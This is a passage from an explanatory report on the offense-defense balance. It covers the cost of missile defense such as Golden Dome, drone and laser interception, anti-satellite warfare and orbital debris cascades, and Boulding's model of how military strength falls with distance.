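The difference between the missiles comes mostly from the time available to intercept them. Against a Hwasong-15, the defense could fire 65 seconds after launch and would have to hit the missile by 285 seconds, so it would have 220 seconds. Against a Hwasong-18, it would have only 120. An interceptor spends about 40 seconds accelerating and covers half as much ground as it would at full speed, so it effectively loses 20 seconds in each case, leaving 200 seconds against the Hwasong-15 and 100 against the Hwasong-18. With half the time, an interceptor can reach only half as far and cover a quarter of the area, so the defense needs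 four times as many.

These numbers favor the defense. They are based on the assumptions that every interceptor works, North Korea uses no countermeasures, and the United States does not try to protect Alaska or the northern parts of its coasts and the Midwest.

The study estimated that a system to stop one Hwasong-15 would cost $8 billion to $13 billion with no decision time, and a system to stop ten would cost $100 billion to $180 billion with 30 seconds of decision time. Each additional missile would cost North Korea about $20 million and force the United States to spend roughly 1,000 times as much. Dividing the study's totals by the cost of the missiles gives a lower ratio, between 400 and 900.

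The estimates use 2012 prices, and launching satellites has become much cheaper since then. According to the study, SpaceX expected to build and launch its Starlink internet satellites for about $3 million per tonne. At that price, the 240 tonnes of interceptors needed for one more Hwasong-15 would cost $720 million, which is still 36 times the cost of the missile. Interceptors that have to hit a missile are also much harder to build than internet satellites.

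### Golden Dome

The United States is now trying to build such a system. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defense of the whole country against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The program, Golden Dome, would combine interceptors in orbit with others on land and at sea.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system that met the order's goals would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit making up 60 percent of that. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* describes a constellation of 7,800 interceptors, at an average of $22 million each, that could engage ten missiles at once. Atmospheric drag would bring each interceptor down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

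By these figures, stopping each of the ten missiles requires 780 interceptors, which cost about $17 billion and last five years. That cost is around 860 times the American Physical Society's price for a North Korean missile. Cheaper launches would hardly change this, because CBO already assumed a low launch price, and launches account for less than 5 percent of the orbital layer's cost. Defense One (2026) reported that the system would cost $448 billion without interceptors in orbit.

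Independent estimates of Golden Dome's cost vary widely because nobody outside the program knows exactly what it will include. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion. Interceptors in orbit account for most of the difference.

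General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome program, says it will cost $185 billion over ten years. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that Guetlein complained that outside groups just multiply the price of an old system. He also told Congress that the program would not produce the interceptors designed to hit missiles during launch if they proved unaffordable. General Chance Saltzman, as head of the Space Force, said he was confident that American companies would solve the technical problems.

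Outsiders can't easily check the official figure. The Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). On September 17, 2026, Guetlein described narrower goals than those in the president's order, with priority given to defending against attacks by smaller hostile states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. A first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing defenses, and a second would add newer technologies, including beam weapons, by 2035.

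This probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates, since a smaller objective costs less to meet. CBO said its system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. The narrower plan is also easier to justify by Costlow's argument, because a state with ten missiles can't quickly add a hundred more.

Twelve companies passed the first ground tests of the orbital interceptors in the summer of 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027, but funding is less certain. Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, reported Guetlein's appeal for support in August. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated that $18 billion requested for the program was unlikely to pass.

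### Drones and missiles in Ukraine and the Middle East

Recent wars have tested cheaper weapons in far larger numbers. On the night of April 13, 2024, Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel. The Israeli military said it and its allies stopped 99 percent of them. A former financial adviser to the Israeli chief of staff estimated that the night's defense cost more than $1 billion, or over $3 million for each incoming weapon.

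Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel during the twelve-day war of June 2025, and Israel said it intercepted 86 percent of those it tried to stop. American crews helped by firing 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, according to press reports. These cost around $13 million each, and the United States may have used a quarter of its stock. At its recent rate of about a dozen purchases a year, it would have needed about a decade to replace them.

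For the United States, the shortage of interceptors became a more immediate problem than their price, because more money could not immediately produce more missiles. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin agreed to raise production of the newest Patriot missile from about 600 a year to 2,000 over seven years. After further Iranian and Houthi attacks in June 2026, experts warned in Defense One that the United States had too few interceptors to deter a war with China.

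Russia has relied more on the number of weapons it launches. On September 7, 2025, it sent 810 drones and decoys and 13 missiles into Ukraine in a single night. Ukraine's air force said it stopped 747 of the drones, or 92 percent, but only 4 of the missiles. Using three Patriot missiles on each of those 747 drones would have cost about $9 billion and used up more than three years of production at 600 missiles a year.

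Ukraine could stop so many drones only because it used cheaper methods for most of them. Soldiers shoot at drones with anti-aircraft cannons and machine guns on pickup trucks, and other units jam the drones' navigation. Thousands of microphones, which cost a few hundred dollars each, pick up the sound of their engines. In 2025, Ukraine also began mass-producing interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. These methods bring the cost ratio below one, as in the example, although a gun or a small drone protects only the area around it.

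High interception rates against drones and short-range rockets don't show that a defense against nuclear missiles would work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* makes this point about Iron Dome, whose supporters claim it stops 80 to 90 percent of simple rockets. Letting one rocket in ten through may be tolerable if it carries a few kilograms of explosive, but letting through one nuclear warhead in ten would be a catastrophe.

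### What a laser shot costs

Lasers could have the lowest ratio of all. A 100-kilowatt laser that turns a third of its electricity into light uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours in a five-second shot, which costs less than ten cents. The British government puts the cost of firing its DragonFire laser at about £10 a shot, which probably covers more than electricity.

Both figures leave out the price of the laser itself. If the laser costs $100 million and destroys 500 drones before it wears out, that adds $200,000 per drone destroyed. If it destroys 5,000, it adds $20,000, half the price of the drone in the example.

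Lasers do worse on Nitze's test, because a laser like the 10-kilometer one in the earlier example can destroy only about 40 slow drones before the rest of a wave arrives. For every 40 drones added to the wave, the defender has to buy another $100 million laser. That is $2.5 million per extra drone, more than 60 times what the drone costs. So a laser is extremely cheap against drones that arrive a few at a time but can be expensive against hundreds that arrive together.

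### What production decides and what physics decides

At technological maturity, much of the price difference between a drone and an interceptor would disappear. The newest Patriot missile weighs a little under 400 kilograms and a Shahed-type drone about 200. Three missiles fired at one drone therefore weigh between 5 and 6 times as much as the drone, though they cost 300 times as much. The rest of the price difference comes from the missile's sensors and engine, its small production runs, and the way governments buy weapons. A civilization that could build anything from energy and raw materials would face few of these extra costs.

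Time and speed would still matter. A radar that detects a drone 30 kilometers away gives the defender ten minutes, enough to fire one interceptor at a time. A nuclear warhead covers the same distance in about four seconds, and *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) puts the final phase of its flight at about 30 seconds. The defender therefore has to fire all the interceptors meant for that warhead at once, which takes 2.4 times as many as firing one at a time if each is 80 percent reliable. Better computers can shorten the time the defender needs to decide, but not the interceptor's flight time.

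Physics often helps the defender when an interceptor meets its target head-on, because the target's speed adds to the energy of the impact. At a closing speed of 10 kilometers per second, each kilogram of interceptor carries about 12 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, so a small object can destroy a much heavier one. An interceptor approaching from behind must be faster than its target. Ukraine's cheap interceptors can outrun a propeller-driven drone but struggle to catch the jet-powered versions Russia has introduced. In air, doubling the speed of either the interceptor or its target takes roughly eight times the power.

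Decoys are cheap in space because, without air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender can wait until drag separates them in the atmosphere, but then it has only seconds left. It could also push each object slightly with a beam and see which ones move easily, though this takes time and equipment. Decoys for drones, by contrast, have to stay in the air and keep up with the real ones, so they need wings and an engine.

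Hammes (2021) points out in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* that a defender using beam weapons on land can draw on the national power grid, while an attacker has to carry its own power supply. This advantage would remain however much generators improved, as long as the attacker had to come close.

The absentee problem also comes from physics, because any satellite that coasts in low orbit has to keep moving, but how severe it is depends on technology. In the North Korean example, an interceptor that reached 20 kilometers per second almost at once would cut the number needed for each missile from about 1,400 to fewer than 60. The attacker could respond with a faster launch. If the missile finished burning before leaving the thick part of the atmosphere, an interceptor from orbit would have to survive a dive through the air at very high speed to reach it.

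An attacker can open a gap in the constellation by destroying only the interceptors within range of its missiles. If the defender keeps one interceptor in range for each missile, an attacker with four missiles needs to destroy only four interceptors. The American Physical Society estimates that other satellites would fill such a gap in about 200 seconds, but a fast-burning missile finishes burning in only 100. According to Lair and colleagues, a 1990 study by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put the cost ratio at about 40 to 1 in favor of small ground-launched weapons against undefended interceptors in orbit. A constellation could therefore fail Nitze's test of survival even if each interceptor cost no more than the missile it was meant to stop.

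## War in Earth orbit and the spread of debris

Like other satellites, the orbital interceptors in Golden Dome would usually take far fewer resources to destroy than to protect. Many military writers therefore treat low Earth orbit, the region within about 2,000 kilometers of the ground, as the standard example of offense dominance. An attack there can also cause damage for decades, because fragments of one satellite can hit others.

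### Why a single satellite is hard to defend

A satellite has no cover, and anyone with a good radar can predict its path. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, adds that every kilogram of protection leaves less mass for cameras, antennas and fuel. Satellites often stay in orbit for 10 to 15 years, so a weapon is usually newer than the satellite it targets. The attacker may not have to fire, because a satellite that changes orbit to escape may no longer be able to do its job.

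Small objects in orbit are destructive because they move so fast. At an altitude of 550 kilometers, satellites travel at about 7.6 kilometers per second, and two that cross at a random angle collide at about 10 kilometers per second on average. At that speed, a kilogram carries as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT. Lewis and Kessler, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, assume that a collision at this speed breaks up a whole satellite if it is less than 1,250 times as heavy as the object that hits it. By this rule, a 0.68-kilogram fragment can destroy an 850-kilogram satellite.

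A weapon launched from the ground straight up into the path of a satellite at 550 kilometers meets it at 7.6 kilometers per second. Almost all the energy of the collision comes from the satellite's own motion, so the attacker only has to supply the energy to lift the weapon, which is at least 5 megajoules per kilogram. Putting the same weapon into orbit would take about 34 megajoules per kilogram, because it would also need enough sideways speed to stay up.

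Satellites can dodge if they have enough time. Changing a satellite's speed by 0.1 meters per second along its path puts it about 26 kilometers from its predicted position a day later, which is plenty to avoid a piece of debris. But a missile from the ground can arrive within minutes and steer toward its target. Larger changes to an orbit use a lot of fuel. Tilting the orbit by one degree takes a change in velocity of about 130 meters per second.

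### How one collision leads to others

In 1978, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA described how collisions between satellites could create a belt of debris around the Earth. If satellites are spread evenly through a region and move in random directions, the number of collisions per second is:

collision rate = ½ × *n*² × *A* × *v* × *V*

Here *n* is the number of satellites per unit of volume, *A* is the area within which two of them collide, *v* is their typical relative speed and *V* is the volume of the region. The rate depends on the square of *n* because each extra satellite can both hit others and be hit.

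*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to the most crowded layer of Starlink satellites. Its figures imply about 3,600 satellites in a layer 30 kilometers thick. If none of them could maneuver, about every 11 days two would pass within 10 meters of each other, close enough that their long solar panels might collide. With twice as many satellites, this would happen about every 3 days.

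Each collision also produces fragments that can cause further collisions. Lewis and Kessler found that the breakup of a satellite typically leaves about 112 fragments heavy enough to break up another satellite of the same mass. Whether the collisions continue depends on how many fragments hit something before they fall out of orbit.

Suppose each of these fragments has a 1 in 224 chance of destroying a satellite. Each breakup then causes half of another on average, so one accident leads to an average of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 breakups in total. If the chance is 1 in 112, each breakup causes one more on average, and the chain continues for as long as operators keep replacing lost satellites. This is a debris cascade, often called Kessler syndrome.

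### Altitude and the limits of current models

Even hundreds of kilometers up, air slows a fragment until it falls. The air gets thinner with altitude, so higher fragments have more time to hit something. In Lewis and Kessler's model, the number of satellites a region can hold before a cascade begins is proportional to the density of its air.

In a model of the satellites and rocket stages in orbit in March 2025, the number of objects was at or above the threshold for a runaway cascade of collisions at nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 kilometers. In a runaway cascade, the number of fragments keeps growing without limit, though not necessarily quickly. According to Thiele and colleagues, a cascade takes decades to centuries to develop, which makes it a poor weapon for winning a short war.

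The model also assumed that satellites never dodge, so Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, considers its results probably too pessimistic. Lewis tested 16 existing or planned constellations (groups of satellites that work together) with a version that includes maneuvers and the disposal of old satellites. Each constellation was treated as if it were alone in an empty orbit, which favors the operators. Even so, after reasonable changes to the assumed satellite designs, six constellations exceeded the runaway threshold, and three more would cause debris to grow to a higher but stable level.

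The result depends on more than the number of satellites. A planned Starlink service with 15,000 satellites stayed below both thresholds, while Eutelsat Next, with 528 smaller ones, exceeded the lower threshold. At 1,800 kilometers, where there is almost no air, Lewis calculated a runaway threshold of less than one satellite for a design similar to Amazon's.

These peacetime results depend on satellites being able to maneuver, which an enemy might prevent. Lewis found that one planned constellation of 10-kilogram satellites passed the test if the satellites had engines, but exceeded the runaway threshold at every altitude above 360 kilometers if they did not.

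### What happens if the maneuvers stop

Thiele and colleagues proposed the CRASH Clock to measure how much satellites depend on maneuvers to avoid collisions. It estimates the average time until two tracked objects pass close enough to collide if every satellite stops maneuvering. The clock stood at 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days on May 4, 2026. At the latest value, the chance of such an encounter within 24 hours of maneuvers stopping is about 33 percent.

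The exact number of days is less reliable than the trend. Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision* reported the first published estimate for June 2025, 2.8 days. The Outer Space Institute, which hosts the clock, says the researchers revised their paper after feedback, and the estimate for that month is now 5.5 days. They count two satellites passing within 10 meters of each other as a possible collision. With a limit of 4.8 meters, the estimate rises to 23 days. But with either limit, the time fell by a factor of about 30 between 2018 and 2025.

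Starlink satellites made 148,696 maneuvers to avoid collisions between June and November 2025, one every 1.8 minutes. An attacker who broke into the system that controls them could therefore cause a collision within days without launching anything. However, the CRASH Clock doesn't predict a cascade. Thiele and colleagues expect that satellites could keep operating after a major collision, but with a higher risk of damage.

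### Anti-satellite tests

Four countries have destroyed satellites in tests, in each case one of their own. The results show how much altitude matters.

| Test | Altitude | Tracked fragments | How long they stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1985 | 525 km | 285 | All fell within about 15 years |
| China, 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,000 | Many will stay for decades or centuries |
| India, 2019 | 274 km | About 130 | The last fell after about three years |
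| Russia, 2021 | About 485 km | More than 1,500 | Most fell within a few years |

The Chinese and American satellites had similar masses, but the Chinese projectile weighed about 600 kilograms, compared with 16 for the American one, and the Chinese satellite was in a higher orbit. India chose a target in a very low orbit, so most of the debris soon fell. Some fragments lasted longer because the collision threw them into higher orbits.

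Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 6,904 tracked fragments from all tests by the four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. The 2025 edition gave 6,851 and 2,920. Allowing for the 53 fragments added to the count, about 200 fell out of orbit in a year. The rest will probably take longer to fall than this rate suggests, because the lowest fragments fall first.

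### A nuclear explosion in orbit

X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space can damage any satellite in direct view, but they weaken quickly with distance. At 1,000 kilometers, a 1-megaton explosion delivers at most 330 joules per square meter, about what sunlight delivers in a quarter of a second. X-rays do far more harm to electronics than sunlight does, however.

The explosion also releases fast electrons, which Earth's magnetic field can trap for months or years. Satellites pass through these electrons on every orbit, and the radiation eventually ruins their electronics. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometers above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Over the following months, the trapped radiation disabled roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

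Garretson (2026), in *Resilience from Above*, expects a modern explosion to do much more damage. Nearly every satellite in low orbit might fail within a week or a month (the article gives both figures), and the dead satellites could start colliding within days. New satellites might not survive the radiation for about a year and a half. Experimental radio transmitters that drive electrons out of Earth's magnetic field could shorten this to several months. Garretson argues for factories on the Moon that could build replacements, and the estimates depend heavily on the weapon's yield and altitude. But Starfish Prime shows that one explosion can disable satellites far beyond the reach of its initial flash.

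Dispersing satellites doesn't protect them from such an attack, because Earth's magnetic field spreads the electrons around the planet. One weapon and a fairly small rocket could force the defender to spend tens of billions of dollars on replacements. A defender could shield its satellites in advance. Two millimeters of aluminum can stop a 1-million-electronvolt electron, but some electrons from a nuclear explosion have several times that energy, and solar panels can't work behind metal. Satellites in much higher orbits would be safer from an explosion in low orbit, but they need larger antennas and telescopes to do the same work.

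### The case for offense dominance

Brian Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, makes a broader argument based on costs in *Offensive Dominance in Space*. Goodman compares a GPS constellation costing about $11.9 billion with a $420 radio device that stopped a nearby drone from using it. In another of Goodman's examples, the United States spent $40 million to $60 million in 2008 to shoot down a failed spy satellite that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

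These comparisons overstate the attacker's advantage because they divide the cost of the attack by the price of the target instead of the cost of protecting it. A small jammer affects only nearby GPS receivers, so the defender needs a better antenna on the drone rather than another $11.9 billion constellation. Goodman also uses "offense dominant" in Van Evera's loose sense, in which attack may still be harder than defense.

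Another of Goodman's reasons is that cheaper launches let a country put more weapons into orbit, although they also let it replace lost satellites. Goodman adds that a satellite that can refuel or repair another can also approach an enemy satellite and damage it. Better tracking makes targets easier to find. It also helps defenders notice an approaching weapon, but Goodman thinks this matters less, since a known satellite can still carry a weapon the defenders don't know about.

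Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, reaches a similar conclusion from the work of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who argued that defense is the stronger form of war. On land, defenders can fight from fortified positions, hide and draw on nearby supplies, while attackers tend to lose strength as they advance. Kleitz argues that space removes most of these advantages. The best defense would then be a "parallel offensive", an immediate counterattack that keeps the enemy from controlling the course of the war. An article in The Space Review also draws on Clausewitz, but treats the strength of defense as the best basis for a space strategy.

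Kleitz's account fits individual satellites well. But a counterattack works by destroying the enemy's remaining weapons or making the enemy afraid to attack, and it doesn't save a satellite the enemy has already hit. Both sides therefore have a reason to strike before they lose their own weapons. Kleitz accepts that an offensive advantage makes first strikes more tempting, but thinks deterrence and arms control could reduce the danger.

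### Thousands of cheap satellites

The balance changes if the attacker wants to stop a service rather than destroy one satellite. Townsend thinks offense has a strong advantage against a single satellite, while the balance is roughly even for a constellation, depending on its size and how easily the owner can replace satellites. Defense has a slight advantage when the target is a country's overall ability to use space, because the country can switch to other satellites, including commercial ones. An attacker who then targets those satellites may hit one that belongs to a neutral country.

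Van Son's *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain* makes the stronger claim that large constellations have shifted the balance decisively toward defense. When Starlink had 3,271 satellites, Van Son estimated that each cost $1.84 million to build and launch. The missile that the United States used in 2008 costs about $9.5 million. Destroying the whole constellation with one missile per satellite would cost about $31 billion, roughly five times the $6 billion needed to replace it. Losing a single satellite would make almost no difference to users, because their terminals would connect to another.

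At today's prices, an anti-satellite weapon is not always cheaper than its target, but that could change. The projectile in the American test of 1985 weighed about 16 kilograms. Lifting that much to 550 kilometers takes at least 80 megajoules, while putting a 575-kilogram satellite into orbit takes about 19,000. If energy determined the price of both, as it might at technological maturity, the attacker would have a very large advantage.

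Defenders could respond with smaller satellites, but replacing even a satellite that weighed no more than the projectile would take about seven times as much energy as launching the projectile, because the satellite has to reach orbital speed and the projectile doesn't. The defender would also need decoys, weapons that could stop the projectiles, or satellites much lighter than anything able to find and hit them. Very small satellites can't each carry a large mirror or antenna, so shrinking them would work better for some services than others.

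Some services also have few satellites to spare. Townsend notes that no commercial system can replace the satellites that warn of missile launches. Their main protection is that an attack on them might look like the start of a nuclear war.

### Jamming and maneuver in 2026

The Secure World Foundation examined 13 countries that have or are developing ways to attack satellites and found that they were using only non-destructive methods in active conflicts. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, which include missiles, jammers and beam weapons.

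Van Son's calculation doesn't cover jamming, because a jammer drowns out the signal at a receiver on the ground, and adding more satellites may not help. A jammer 20 kilometers from a receiver is also about 1,000 times closer than a GPS satellite, so it needs only a millionth of the power to produce an equally strong signal. The defender can change frequencies or use an antenna that blocks signals from the jammer's direction. Iran has greatly expanded its jamming, and the Secure World Foundation also describes the use of false signals there against Starlink.

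Jamming attacks are local and usually stop when the jammer does, so they don't give the attacker control of the orbit. But if an army needs satellite navigation on a particular day, it may not help much that the satellites still work the next day.

More maneuverable satellites could help both attackers and defenders. At CSIS's May 2026 discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said that two Chinese satellites appeared to have refueled repeatedly in geostationary orbit in 2025. One of their maneuvers used about six years' worth of fuel. A satellite that can refuel can dodge more often, but it can also chase others. Samson said that four countries now have policies to look into "bodyguard" satellites, which would presumably protect more valuable ones.

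Clayton Swope of CSIS, a research group in Washington, was more worried about satellites that share another satellite's orbital plane than about ones that pass close by. A satellite in the same plane needs little fuel to reach its target, and operators would have no reason to put an ordinary communications or imaging satellite there. An attacker can therefore complete the most fuel-intensive part of the maneuver in peacetime and leave the defender little time to respond.

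### Replacing satellites after an attack

A defender that can launch quickly may recover from losses that would otherwise be permanent. According to Goodman, the American price of launching a kilogram into low orbit fell from $11,600 in 2004 to $1,500 in 2018. But launch sites are large, fixed targets. Garretson points out that the United States has only two major ones, and an enemy could attack them at the same time as the satellites.

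Debris is much less of an obstacle to the rockets themselves. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a rough research note, calculates that a rocket on its way to deep space spends only about eight minutes in the most crowded region. At today's debris levels, about one launch in 2 million would suffer a fatal collision. Even after a severe accidental cascade, about 78 percent of launches would get through under pessimistic assumptions.

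An attacker could instead release millimeter-sized pellets. By Forethought's formula, about 60,000 tonnes of them would hit each departing rocket ten times on average. (The note gives 6,000 tonnes, apparently because of a mistake in converting from kilograms.) If every hit were fatal, about one rocket in 22,000 would survive. At $1,000 per kilogram, launching the pellets would cost about $60 billion.

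Shielding could protect most rockets from this attack. A thin outer sheet can shatter a 2-gram fragment into a cloud that spreads before reaching the main wall. Forethought estimates that a main wall 0.66 centimeters thick could then stop the cloud, while a single solid wall would need to be 4.6 centimeters thick to stop the fragment. If shielding made 99 percent of hits harmless, about 90 percent of rockets would survive the ten impacts.

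Satellites would fare much worse because they have to stay in the debris. In the same cloud, each square meter of a satellite would take around 6,000 hits a year. Even if shielding stopped 99 percent of them, 60 a year would still be fatal. Debris can therefore make an orbit unusable for satellites even though rockets can still pass through it.

### Closing an orbit without gaining it

Debris hits the attacker's satellites as readily as the defender's, so an attacker can use it to make an orbit unusable but not to take control of it. This gives a country with many satellites a strong reason to prefer jamming. The reason is weaker for a country that has few satellites or is already losing the use of its own. Garretson names North Korea as a country that might lose little from a nuclear explosion in orbit. In such a contest, the side with less in space has an advantage because it has less to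 lose, whether or not its weapons are better.

An article in Small Wars Journal argues that a country can seize an orbit by force or by occupying it first. If, as Lewis's thresholds suggest, a region can hold only so many satellites before debris starts to multiply, a country could occupy it by filling it first, which would leave no safe room for others. But the occupier would depend on its rivals' restraint, since any of them could ruin the region by adding more satellites or breaking up a few.

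Forethought considers a more ambitious plan, in which a country builds a self-sufficient base beyond Earth and then fills low orbit with debris to keep its rivals from following. The country would lose its own satellites in low orbit but might gain sole access to the rest of space. Forethought thinks this would probably fail. Other countries could attack the launch sites while the debris was going up, launch their own spacecraft before the orbit filled, or shield later rockets. The attacker would also have to keep replacing the smallest pellets, because air drags small objects down faster than large ones of the same material.

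## How distance and terrain weaken an attacker on Earth

An army has to cross the land or sea between its home and its target, and it needs supplies for as long as it stays. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that military strength therefore falls with distance from home, which he summarized as "the further, the weaker" (quoted in Pickering, 2012, *Proximity, maps and conflict*). He called the rate of this decline the loss-of-strength gradient.

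### Boulding's model

In the simplest version, strength falls in a straight line. If a country has strength *H* at home and loses *g* for each kilometer, then:

strength at distance *x* = *H* − *gx*

Suppose country A has a strength of 100 at home (*H*ᴬ), country B has 80 (*H*ᴮ), and each loses 0.02 units per kilometer from home (*g*). A loses 20 units over 1,000 kilometers, so it reaches B with 80. If the two are farther apart, B is stronger on its own ground, even though it is weaker overall. In general, the weaker country is secure at home if the distance between them is greater than (*H*ᴬ − *H*ᴮ)/*g*.

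If a unit of strength costs both countries the same, the model also gives the offense-defense balance for an invasion of B.

| Distance | A's strength on arrival | Home strength A needs to match B | Ratio of attack cost to defense cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 90 | 90 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 km | 80 | 100 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 km | 60 | 120 | 1.5 |
| 4,000 km | 20 | 160 | 2 |

The two countries might also fight over something between them. If they are 2,000 kilometers apart, they are equally strong at a point 1,500 kilometers from A, where each has 70 units. Countries with unequal overall strength may therefore be evenly matched at the place they are fighting over. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that research on power and conflict generally overlooks this effect.

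If strength falls in a straight line with distance, an army loses the same 20 units over 1,000 kilometers whether it sets out with 100 or 10,000. If both countries became 100 times stronger, B would be secure only beyond 100,000 kilometers, and no two places on Earth are that far apart. It may be more realistic to assume that an army loses a fixed share of its strength, such as 20 percent per 1,000 kilometers. B would then be secure beyond 1,000 kilometers however many times stronger both countries became.

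In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's book, Schelling (1963) objected that the model leaves out uncertainty. Boulding's lines suggest that an attacker will advance to the point of equal strength and stop, but in practice an army that goes too far may lose much of what it has taken. In *Risk Distance*, Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016) use the term for the distance beyond which it would be imprudent to continue. They distinguish it from distance in kilometers and from the cost of covering them.

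A weaker country can also survive by inflicting more losses than the attacker will accept. Schelling gives the example of a Swiss force that attacked an invading French army in 1444 despite being outnumbered fifteen to one. All the Swiss died, but they killed twice their own number, and the French withdrew.

Historical data give the model some support. Pickering measured the distance between countries in ten ways and found that it was still related to conflict after 1945. But neighbors also have more to quarrel about, so this doesn't show how much strength an army loses on the way. Boulding himself had decided by 1989 that it was "virtually impossible" to measure a country's power.

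### Why strength falls with distance

Distance weakens an attacker most obviously by making its army harder to supply. Suppose an army needs 1,000 tonnes of supplies a day, and each truck carries 10 tonnes and covers 400 kilometers a day. If the depot is 200 kilometers away, each truck can make one round trip a day, so the army needs 100 trucks. At 1,000 kilometers, a round trip takes five days and the army needs 500 trucks. The extra fuel matters less, because a truck that burns 40 liters per 100 kilometers uses 800 liters on the longer round trip, which weighs about 7 percent as much as its cargo.

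A longer road also gives the defender more chances to attack the supply trucks. If it destroys 2 percent of them in every 100 kilometers, only 82 percent survive a 1,000-kilometer trip. Meanwhile, the defender has time to dig in and bring up reserves, usually on ground it knows better.

Most of these disadvantages come from the limits of the attacker's technology rather than from physical law. Moving a load along level ground at a steady speed takes energy only to overcome friction and drag, and a mature power could reduce both. It could also recover most of the energy it used to get the load moving. Good maps and sensors could remove much of the defender's advantage in local knowledge.

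An attacker would still have to move, and travel would still take time. Hammes points out that a moving force produces signals that sensors can detect, while defenders can watch from prepared positions and emit no signals until they fire.

### Missiles, forward bases and cyberattacks

Boulding thought that modern technology was making distance less important, because armed forces had become cheaper to transport and because of "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile" (quoted in Military Wiki). A nuclear warhead does as much damage after 10,000 kilometers as after 1,000, though it needs a larger rocket.

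Boulding also argued that longer range makes it harder to aim and to know whether a shot has hit. Schelling doubted that distance itself was the main problem. During the Battle of the Marne in 1914, German headquarters lost almost all contact with its armies, and a lieutenant colonel it had sent to the front gave the order to retreat. Better communications have since removed much of this difficulty.

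An attacker can also keep forces near the enemy in peacetime. Boulding thought the United States would gain more from stationing troops in Europe than from increasing its total strength. If A kept its whole force at a well-stocked base 500 kilometers from B, it would arrive with 90 units instead of the 60 left after traveling 2,000 kilometers. Supplies still have to travel the full distance, but they can do so slowly and safely before the war. However, the base becomes a target, and Hammes notes that missiles hidden in shipping containers could strike bases almost anywhere in the world.

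Demarest and colleagues suggest that B could push the point of equal strength toward A even if A had added more strength than B. In the straight-line model, B would also have to change one of the gradients, for instance by building its own bases. If the gradients stay the same, the point depends only on the difference between the two home strengths, so it always moves toward the country that added less.

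In a 2007 article, K. Webb defended the gradient against Boulding's later view. Webb argued that transport was not becoming permanently easier and that air power had not permanently replaced ground forces stationed abroad, because rivals can respond to any improvement in mobility and no country stays a great power forever. The first reason would still apply to two mature powers, but the second has little bearing on a contest between equals. Webb also calculated that ships carried about 85 percent of the dry cargo sent to the Gulf War of 1990–1991, so even the world's richest military still depended mainly on slow transport.

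Distance weakens cyberattacks least, because a command can reach a computer anywhere on Earth in a fraction of a second. So far, though, they have had limited effect as weapons. Hammes notes that Stuxnet reportedly damaged about 20 percent of Iran's uranium centrifuges, yet Iranian production rose during the same period. An attack on a fully automated country could do far more damage if the country's encryption failed.

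Long range adds more to an attacker's ability to destroy than to its ability to occupy. A missile has to work only once, when it arrives, while an occupying force needs supplies every day and has to protect the route they take.

### Water as a barrier to invasion

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that large bodies of water make conquest especially difficult, an effect he calls the "stopping power of water". Blagden (2021) writes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that Mearsheimer uses this effect to explain why neither Britain nor the United States, each the strongest country of its time, tried to conquer the major powers of Europe and Asia.

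Part of the reason is cost. In Blagden's example, the money that buys rifles for two soldiers on land may buy a rifle and a boat for only one marine. Defenders can also attack the boats on the way. In 1940, Germany drove the British army out of France but couldn't follow it across the Channel, because it controlled neither the sea nor the air around Britain. The Allies later had the same problem in the other direction. They first agreed to invade France in 1942 but didn't land in Normandy until 1944, after assembling the largest amphibious force in history.

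The war against Japan shows how much an attacker's difficulties depend on its objective. By 1945, Japan could no longer seriously contest control of the sea, and American bombers were destroying its cities. But the United States still expected very heavy losses if it invaded the main islands. Blagden notes that this gave it a reason to use nuclear weapons instead.

Technology can make water a stronger or weaker barrier. Aircraft carriers made it easier to attack across an ocean, and anti-ship missiles made it harder again. Hammes thinks missiles on land have a large advantage over ships, because they can hide among buildings and trees while ships are in the open. But fewer of these missiles can reach a fleet that stays far from shore, so the defender's strength falls with distance too. A mature power could probably cross an ocean easily, but its ships would still have nowhere to hide on the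 surface.

### Terrain and skill

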